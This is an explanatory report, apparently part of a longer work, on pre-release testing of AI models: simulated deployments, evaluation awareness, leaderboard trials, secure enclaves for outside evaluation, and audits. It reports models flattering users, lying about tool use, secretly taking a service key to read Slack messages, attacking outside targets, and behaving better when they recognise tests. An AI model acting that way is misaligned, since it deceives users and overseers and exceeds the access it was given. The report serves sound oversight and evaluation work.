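That trial had the right people and the right conditions, and the fault was presumably common enough that many testers encountered it. More testers would not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring approval through signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often enjoy flattery. It had also begun training the model on those ratings, which probably contributed to the fault. Newport's depth recorder had a similar weakness, because it had the same error as the torpedo it was checking.

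OpenAI did not blame secrecy. It had not announced the update in advance, but only because it expected the change to be subtle. It then began adding tests for flattery to its launch process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and comment on them directly. Written comments can identify problems, such as flattery, that a thumbs-up cannot express.

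### Replaying real conversations

Most tests before release use prompts that somebody invented, or chose because they were difficult. These can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it will. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described tests built from conversations that people had really had with its models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed the idea in 2026 and checked it against four releases in the GPT-5 series. Their method has five steps:

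1. Take a random sample of recent conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another AI model count the known kinds.
5. After the release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

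Users never see the new model's replies, so the developer gets realistic prompts from many outsiders without telling them anything. This suits a secretive company well if it already has a popular product.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The predicted and actual rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which reuse difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 comparable cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 and the older tests did so in seven.

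The correlation overstates how well the simulation predicts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others. Even a forecast that each rate will stay the same would probably correlate well with the results. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller error than that naive forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It was more useful when rates changed substantially, with a smaller error on eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

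The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

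Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their method would have revealed it before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, they underestimated its rate by a factor of 21. They forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, perhaps the item closest to GPT-4o's flattery, but the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level.

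To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any remaining error had to come from the simulation, because the users' messages were now the ones GPT-5.4 had received in use. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected.

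The GPT-5.4 figures are also not quite forecasts. OpenAI registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The original predictions did not beat either the older tests or the naive forecast by a statistically significant margin.

### Rare faults and working agents

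Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the detection formula, the chance of seeing it is about 10%. Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 was designed to catch any that occurred in at least about three replies in 100,000. In a product that produces a billion replies a day, a fault just below that threshold would occur almost 30,000 times a day.

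The method also stops after one reply, so if a new model flatters someone who then confides in it more, the simulation misses the later messages. Early experiments with longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but they may be weak evidence about harm that builds up over weeks. Old conversations cannot include requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them.

Agents are even harder to simulate, because one task can involve hundreds of actions that depend on files, websites and other software. Running an unreleased model on live systems might cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI uses a second AI model to simulate the tools' responses. To check how realistic the simulations were, it used another model as a judge to tell real records from simulated ones in pairs. At first, the judge mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6%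 of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

OpenAI used this approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the flagged attempts, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The replays didn't compromise secrecy because the tasks came from inside the company, but for the same reason the tasks may not resemble the public's. Google had this problem when it tested Buzz on its staff.

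Using a model can also improve later tests. When one of its models for long tasks caused incidents inside the company, OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the failures. It found that versions that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation using public data. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they were based on OpenAI's recent private data. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model could therefore make a useful estimate without seeing any customer's conversations.

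### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness mainly weakens tests that look artificial. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of ordinary tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests, but it did so for only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

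A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But if it behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, it will fail less often in the test than in use. Running the test for longer then gives the developer a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the test, but doesn't bring that estimate closer to the failure rate in use.

Models' awareness of being tested has already affected what companies publish. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real emergencies, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests,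 which look for behaviour that goes against what developers or users want.

Developers usually measure awareness by counting how often a model mentions it in its chain of thought.

| Model | Setting | Samples that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tests for scheming | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
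| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |

The last row suggests that even replays are becoming easier to spot. In the original coding tasks, carried out by a mix of models, the rate was only 0.76%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so such mentions do not explain its better record.

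A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. (The 43% is well above the 27.7% in the table, which shows how much these rates depend on the tests and the version.) Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that such a fall is not necessarily good news. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness of being tested.

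Researchers with white-box access can look for this silent awareness in a model's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but that awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

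Awareness of being tested could even make a model look more dangerous than it is. The AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. When the instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet, it attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet use, it attacked such targets in two of 500. Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. Perhaps it would not have attacked a real project. But the AISI noted that in past incidents, other companies' models had described parts of their environment as simulated when the systems were real.

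### Unnamed models on public trial

A developer can let the public try an unannounced model under a codename instead of relying on artificial tests. On Chatbot Arena, a comparison site, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. An unreleased model can take part without visitors knowing who made it. The developer then learns how strangers judge the model's answers to questions the developer did not choose. Marketplaces that sell programmers access to many companies' models can also host models under codenames, and their users are more likely to bring real work.

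The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their games. On the usual scale, a model with score *A* beats a model with score *B* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes.

These votes measure preference much better than safety. A visitor may not notice that a confident answer is false, and can't know whether the model would help somebody else build a weapon. Like thumbs-up ratings, votes can also reward flattery. In April 2025 LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered had been customised to appeal to people (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly released version.

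### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that secret trials had distorted Chatbot Arena's rankings. It counted 27 private versions tested by Meta and ten by Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was preparing to release Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned, so they could test many and release the one that did best. Because every score is partly luck, the highest of several will usually overstate how good that version is.

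Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It calculated that picking the best of 50 would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also dismissed a simulation by Singh and colleagues that found much larger gains, because they had chosen how much the versions varied. Their paper is inconsistent about these gains, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

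LMArena is right that chance can explain a 17-point gap between two identical copies of a model. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. With that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would appear about 22 points better than it was, but more votes would reduce the error.

However, the versions a company tests differ, so if it picks the one visitors like best, the higher score will last. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site has helped the company find its best model. That assumes the best model is the one visitors like most, which GPT-4o gives some reason to doubt.

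The two sides also disagreed about who could run private trials. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory running them and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. Both sides had something at stake, as LMArena was defending its own policy and most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

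Singh and colleagues accepted that developers need anonymity before a release, but they wanted a limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and the publication of every score. LMArena promised less, saying that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response to the paper didn't address unpublished scores. Publishing those scores after the launch would reveal little that a competitor could use, and it would show customers how many attempts the developer had made to get the winning score.

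### Have the users agreed?

Visitors to a comparison site know they are judging unnamed models, so they have agreed to some kind of trial, but people using an ordinary product may not have. OpenAI described the early testing it planned after the GPT-4o update as opt-in, but did not use that term for the small live trials it was already running.

Even on a comparison site, visitors may not realise that a model is unfinished or that its developer will receive their questions. Singh and colleagues explain that a company that runs its own model for the site can collect every prompt sent to that model. Entering more versions brings in more prompts, and their own share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site also releases data it collects.

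A notice could tell visitors all this and warn them not to enter medical details or confidential code. But it could not tell them, before they typed a question, which company would receive it, because that would reveal who made the model.

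## Can outsiders test an AI model without exposing its secrets?

Outsiders can test a secret AI model while learning very little about how it works, and in 2026 two organisations did so without showing the developer their questions. These protections work best when evaluators only need to ask questions and read answers. Evaluators can find more by examining a model's internals, but this is slower and could expose more of its secrets. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had apparently never run the deepest of these tests on a proprietary model.

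### Secrets on both sides

A developer's most valuable secret is its model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it and train away its safeguards.

An evaluator keeps its test questions secret because they lose value if they end up in the training data for a later model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the 1,000 questions in a test. If 300 of the questions leak and the developer trains the next model to answer those safely, its failure rate falls to 7% on the test but is still 10% on questions it has never seen.

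Leaks like this seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

An evaluator who tests a model over the developer's ordinary connection sends every question in plain text. Evaluators have long relied on developers' promises not to store the questions, but those promises are hard to check. The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

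### Three grades of access

A developer has many options between only letting outsiders question a model and giving them its weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these options into three grades, each combining access to the model with information about it. AL1 is black-box access, AL2 is grey-box access and AL3 is white-box access. AL2 gives evaluators a partial view of the model's internals and lets them fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples).

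| Grade | What the evaluator gets | What it can find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, chain of thought, versions without safety training, basic information about training and safeguards | Obvious flaws, some dangerous abilities and jailbreaks | Answers from unreleased models, help with a cyberattack from a version that never refuses |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, the probability of each possible next word, the responses of safety filters, detailed test methods | Hidden abilities that fine-tuning brings out, better estimates of how often the model misbehaves | The model's size and design, ways around its filters |
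| AL3 | Also the model's internal calculations, the filters themselves, details of the training data, full internal reports | Harmful behaviour that questions miss, signs that a model is deliberately underperforming | Training methods, and possibly enough to reconstruct some of the weights |

The middle grade of access is useful partly because it lets evaluators see word probabilities. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. One who can see the probabilities can calculate the rate for a specific short answer from a single attempt, which would help an evaluator who has only three days.

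The same probabilities can reveal the model's design. A language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. An outsider who compares enough sets of scores can work out how long that list is, which gives a clue to the model's size.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without much risk. Even AL3 doesn't require handing over the weights, because the developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators request specific measurements.

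Researchers do not yet agree on what the grades mean. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopted the three labels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, in a project that Google supported. But they put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. A company that promised AL1 access could therefore withhold the chain of thought and still claim to have kept its promise.

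### What the EU code and AEF-1 require

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted by Hurel and colleagues). The code specifies 20 business days for most tests but is much less specific about access. Under the code, "appropriate" practice may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not specify which kinds of access each involves.

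Charnock and colleagues match their three grades to these three standards, which makes AL1 the minimum. For monitoring after release, the code explicitly asks companies to give evaluators the chain of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same before release, because the risks are similar. Companies must also supply the system prompt, training data and earlier test results where these are relevant to the test. Charnock and colleagues accept that others may read the code differently.

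AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, requires that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" to assess the property being tested. The access they need therefore depends on the claim. Evaluators may need only a model's answers to check that it refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but they may need to fine-tune the model or examine its internals to check that it isn't hiding an ability. AEF-1 also recommends giving evaluators information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses, where relevant. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends offering fine-tuning if customers will be able to do it.

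Neither document says exactly when an evaluator needs each kind of access, so the two sides still have to negotiate it for each test.

### Codenames and quiet rooms

The simplest way to protect a developer's secrets is a contract. OpenAI's contracts, for example, prohibit evaluators from revealing most of what they learn about unreleased models. But a contract works only if the evaluator's staff can keep a secret and its computers are secure.

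METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. Staff begin the names of documents and chat channels with the level so that nobody has to remember it. They use a model's codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they use it to refer to the developer too (the "playful-panda lab"). For each test, METR makes a secret copy of its software that only the people working on that test can open.

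Many of the other rules concern everyday mistakes. METR warns staff about meeting titles shown on screens outside meeting rooms and about rooms with poor soundproofing. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also logs slips and near misses, and praises people who handle confidential matters carefully.

These rules restrict what METR's staff can say in public. Staff may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a component, because anyone can check that. Outside official statements, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to having a certain ability, because listeners might guess that they have tried unreleased models. As a result, the people who know most about unreleased models often have to stay out of public arguments about them.

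### Working on the developer's systems

A developer that does not want to rely entirely on evaluators' discretion can limit what they can take away. Charnock and colleagues suggest several methods from other industries. The developer can give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically and open only the files they need for the job. It can log who connected, which files they opened and what they did. It can show the most sensitive documents only in a reading room on its premises, with an escort, and ban outside devices from connecting to wireless networks.

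After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Even if the redaction statement is accurate, the investigation therefore left out what probably matters most for preventing a repeat.

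Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine models during training. It suspects that a model may start scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it before the final version, the only one most evaluators see. According to MINT Research, Apollo proposes three levels of access, covering versions saved during training, the training data, and the developer's decisions when it saw warning signs. Evaluators would need to read large amounts of the model's chain of thought, which could reveal a lot about how the developer trains its models. Apollo would therefore have them work on the developer's machines and limit how fast data could leave. Because the work would run alongside training, it would not have to delay a release.

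Alternatively, the evaluator could send its grading instructions to the developer, which would run the test and report the scores. This protects the developer's data almost completely, but the evaluator has to reveal its methods and trust the scores. Working on the developer's machines can also expose the evaluator's methods, because a log of everything it does will include its questions.

### How a secure enclave works

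A secure enclave can in principle protect both sides at once. Normally, whoever operates a computer can read the data in its memory or secretly run a different program from the one a customer asked for. An enclave is meant to prevent both. Trask and colleagues describe a test between a developer and an evaluator that goes roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. That party can turn the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
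2. The processor creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Anyone who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
3. The processor takes a fingerprint of each layer of software in the enclave. If anyone changes the software, the fingerprint changes. The processor signs the fingerprints with a private key that it derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. This signed report is called an attestation.
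4. Each party uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine processor. It also compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts, and sends no data unless they all match.
5. The developer submits the code that runs the model, and the evaluator submits the code for its test. Each reviews the other's code. They can black out secret passages if a program confirms that those passages use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding numbers together, and none that could send data out.
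6. Both parties send in their secrets through encrypted connections. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
7. The result goes to whichever party, or parties, they agreed on beforehand. The enclave then shuts down.

The comparison in step 4 means little unless the parties know what software a fingerprint stands for. If the source code is public and always produces an identical program, anyone can build it and check the fingerprint.

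The approvals matter as much as the encryption, because the enclave would print out the weights if both parties approved a program that did so. Limiting the size of the results helps protect the weights because they are so large. At one byte each, 744 billion weights take up 744 gigabytes, so an evaluator who could take away 100 megabytes per test would need 7,440 tests to copy them all. But a limit like that would not protect secrets that fit in a single sentence, such as the model's size or a planned release date.

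### Two pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this arrangement in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's confidential questions. A researcher could develop the test on fake versions of the model and the data, then submit the code to the two organisations for approval.

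The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial also exposed one of the developer's secrets, since the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

In 2026 OpenMined's software, PySyft, protected real secrets belonging to both Google and the outside evaluators testing its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. The first evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, and the second was the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

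| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then the Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, as a stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of public data, as a stand-in | Unused questions from a private safety test, then Singapore's own private questions |
| Enclave | NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud | NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud |
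| Published results | Time taken | A description of the method, but no safety scores |

AVERI took its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, hate speech and chemical and biological weapons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's questions were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in that country in particular. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

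AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself, then gave Google a confidential report with a small amount of numerical data. The public knows that such a test can be run, but not the results. If Google cannot see the questions its model failed, the model is harder to fix. For example, knowing that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice about chemicals is less useful than knowing which requests produced the advice. The evaluator could reveal a few failed questions, but would then have to retire them.

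The pilot was a modest test of secrecy in two other ways. Google had made Flash-Lite generally available in July 2025, so nobody had to hide the model's existence or meet a launch date. The enclave held the model's weights and kept the test questions secret, but AVERI had only black-box access, meaning it could send questions and read the answers.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, wrote for Google DeepMind that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That statement rests on several assumptions, most of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The most important one is about Google's code. In the full design, the evaluator can either read each piece of the developer's code or confirm that it uses only harmless operations. Rewriting Gemini's software to allow this was too much work for the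 pilot, so the evaluator, AVERI, knowingly accepted that it could not check some of the code that handled its questions.

Independent experts also could not exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, although its source code is public. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker not colluding against the customer, but Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. There is no sign that Google misused its position. The pilot made cheating harder, but AVERI could not rule it out.

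A flaw in an enclave's software can also make a genuine attestation unreliable. The security company Trail of Bits audited a system that WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI in enclaves, and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious employee of Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load harmful code without changing the fingerprint. Even if the software were perfect, outsiders couldn't inspect the chip's innermost layers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with enclaves.

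### The cost of looking inside

Trask and colleagues report that enclaves add less than 5% to the computing needed for ordinary questions and answers, a figure they take from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. They do not say what enclaves cost in money. As in 2024, they say the main obstacle is the human work of legal agreements and code review, which faster chips do not reduce.

An enclave slows testing more when testers look inside the model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, using enclaves from Tinfoil, which published the paper on its website. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, on eight chips. The enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time when Pour Demain's software recorded the model's internal calculations, compared with 5% to 7% for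 ordinary use.

The enclave encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chips. Normally the chips can replay a long recorded sequence of operations after a single instruction. To copy out the internal calculations, the software has to turn this shortcut off and send the instructions one at a time, so the enclave has to encrypt far more traffic.

Recording the model's internal calculations causes more of the delay than the enclave does. In one set of timings, ordinary use without an enclave took 0.445 seconds. Recording the calculations raised this to 1.567 seconds without an enclave and 2.168 seconds with one. White-box access on a developer's own unprotected servers would therefore take about 3.5 times as long as ordinary use, and adding the enclave would raise that to nearly five times. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could recover some of the lost time by keeping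 the shortcut for the parts of the model that nobody is examining.

Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (2025) warned that enclaves could not combine several AI chips, which limited model size, but Pour Demain used eight a year later. The largest models need many connected machines, and Trask and colleagues describe a double-blind test at that scale as the next milestone. Larger clusters may leak information in new ways, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design.

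*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators selected measurements of a model's internals without revealing its weights. It also proposes limiting how much information could leave the test.

### What thieves got from METR

METR had two security incidents in 2026, a theft of credentials and an accidental exposure. They help show how well founded developers' fear of leaks is. Both are among the seven security risks of outside access that Hurel and colleagues list, which also include model theft and access that outlasts the test.

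The key stolen in March 2026 came from a personal cloud server where a METR researcher was running AI agents. The researcher had written the app with AI, and a bug in it silently turned off the login check. The attacker then got the key by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits that METR valued at about $600,000, which the developer had given to METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use a lot of computing and often produce strange errors, and because nobody had been able to set a spending limit on the key.

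METR's separation of public from secret work did what it was supposed to do, because the researcher had no access to sensitive models.

The separation worked less well in May. The attackers seemed to want money, and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to automate their search for weaknesses and tried to trick METR's staff into giving up their passwords. The connection that METR had accidentally exposed led to the database behind its public website of test transcripts, and a bug would have let a visitor read unpublished results. That database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but somebody had put answers from some sensitive models in it by mistake.

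An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. During the attack, METR had turned off nearly all its public services, including this one. It switched the connection back on a few days later, still unaware of the bug.

This is METR's own account, and METR made minor wording changes after showing a draft to AI companies. But the account suggests that the risk depends heavily on what the evaluator holds. A developer can cancel a stolen key within minutes of noticing the theft, but it can't recall stolen weights. So the fear of theft is a good reason not to send evaluators the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse them a key for a few more weeks.

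An enclave might not have prevented the exposure in May. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI took the model's answers away to grade them, and an evaluator can store such answers in the wrong database even if the model ran in an enclave.

### An inspection the companies could leave

Protecting a company's secrets during outside testing still leaves open who decides what the public is told. In early 2026, METR tried new terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let it examine the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI.

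METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR handled companies' confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what confidential information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. These terms gave METR more independence than it had under earlier agreements with companies such as OpenAI.

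The companies still had a good deal of control. Any company could leave without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked its private report. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR told readers about redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that they removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

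METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. It acknowledges that it did this because it depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future inspections should have clearer standards for disclosure.

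### From testers to auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders routinely audit whole companies. The auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security. They would examine its models, its internal use of AI, its protection against theft and how its managers make decisions.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all frontier AI. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

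To protect secrets, a company might show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises. It could also have an AI system summarise material that it could not share directly. The auditors would give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a shorter version. Drug companies similarly submit confidential files to medicines regulators, but those regulators can refuse to license a drug, while an auditor can only report what it finds.

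An audit can also go out of date within days because companies change their models often. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change.

Some object that outside testing is expensive because companies need staff to supervise evaluators, prepare documents and build secure systems. The people who know how to do this may already be busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would shorten negotiations, and that a company could appoint one person to deal with evaluators. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely show secrets to financial auditors and testing laboratories.

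Independence is harder to secure, because an auditor that depends on a company's money has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose rules to stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and a separate body to audit the auditors. AVERI, which Brundage leads, took no payment for testing Gemini and refuses cash from frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind, whose model it was testing. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that companies could pay for their audits without choosing the auditor.

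A shortage of auditors may limit outside testing more than anything else. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. Brundage and colleagues already worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and a legal deadline could make that more likely if there are too few qualified auditors. They propose an accreditation scheme, but training auditors takes time, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that need auditing.

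## What happens when governments test AI models in secret?

Governments can test unreleased AI models using classified knowledge about threats, which private auditors lack. In 2026 the United States set up such a review and kept both its rules and its tests secret. The review may have made some models safer, but outsiders can't tell what it covers or would miss.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, which could help hackers as well as defenders. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order in response. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test and design a voluntary framework for using it.

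The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A test limited to hacking would not reveal that a model flatters its users or can help design a biological weapon.

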